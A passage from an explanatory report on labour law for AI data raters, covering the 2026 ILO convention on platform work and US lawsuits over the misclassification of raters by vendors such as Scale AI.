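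Some of the protections apply to everyone on a platform, including the rights to join a union, bargain collectively and have a safe and healthy working environment. The last of these could be important for raters who read disturbing material, because they would not first have to prove that they are employees. Platforms must also explain their automated systems, and workers can ask for a written explanation and a human review if a platform decides to withhold pay or close an account.

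Pay depends more on a worker's status. Employees must get at least the minimum wage, while governments only have to consider whether to extend it to the self-employed. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) describes the minimum wage as applying to all platform work regardless of status, but Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* quotes the ILO as saying the convention "encourages" states to extend adequate pay to workers without an employment relationship, which supports the narrower reading.

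The convention requires governments to make sure that workers are classified correctly, guided mainly by how they do the work and how they are paid, but it contains no presumption of employment like the one in the EU directive. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)*, a preliminary legal analysis, finds that most of the text covers self-employed workers but that some provisions let governments adapt the protections to a worker's status. Governments may also exclude certain categories of worker if they justify it.

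The convention's rules on intermediaries may be especially useful in the AI industry, where developers often hire raters through agencies and data vendors. Eurofound (2026), the EU's research agency for working conditions, notes that platforms can't avoid the convention by using third parties or operating across borders, and that governments must define how platforms and intermediaries share responsibility.

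The convention binds only countries that ratify it. According to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*, at least two countries must ratify it, and it takes effect in each of them 12 months later, so it can't apply anywhere before June 2027. The United States, where many data vendors are based, voted against it. But an American vendor that hired raters in a country that had ratified the convention would still have to follow any national law based on it, so ratification by Kenya, India or the Philippines could matter more to raters than American ratification.

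Negotiators had also planned a more detailed, non-binding recommendation on how to apply the convention. The National Law Review says that one accompanies the convention, but Human Rights Watch, which took part in the drafting, reports that negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

### Lawsuits in the United States

American raters have mainly turned to the courts. Cavalier and McKinney both brought cases claiming that vendors in California wrongly treated workers as independent contractors. Such claims are easier to make in California than in many other states because its law presumes, with exceptions for some professions, that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it doesn't control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. A vendor that sells human judgements would struggle to show that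 judging answers lies outside its usual business.

Agape's case suggests that a worker's employment status can change while the job stays much the same. Scale AI first hired her as a contractor in November 2023, made her a full-time hourly employee the following March and put her on a salary in June. She alleges that she did similar work in all three positions and got no meal or rest breaks, even as a full-time employee.

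Scale AI has since paid $12.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified workers in California, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. The settlement didn't decide whether the workers were employees, so other vendors' raters can't rely on it as a precedent. In *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, Morse (2026) reports on a new proposed class action, filed in a federal court in California on behalf of thousands of college students and others who trained AI models.

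A class action covers only people who fit the definition of the class, and usually only if a court approves it. A government investigation could have covered more workers, but in May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped its inquiry into Scale AI, Upwork and the staffing firm HireArt. The department had been looking for violations of federal minimum wage and overtime law since at least August 2024.
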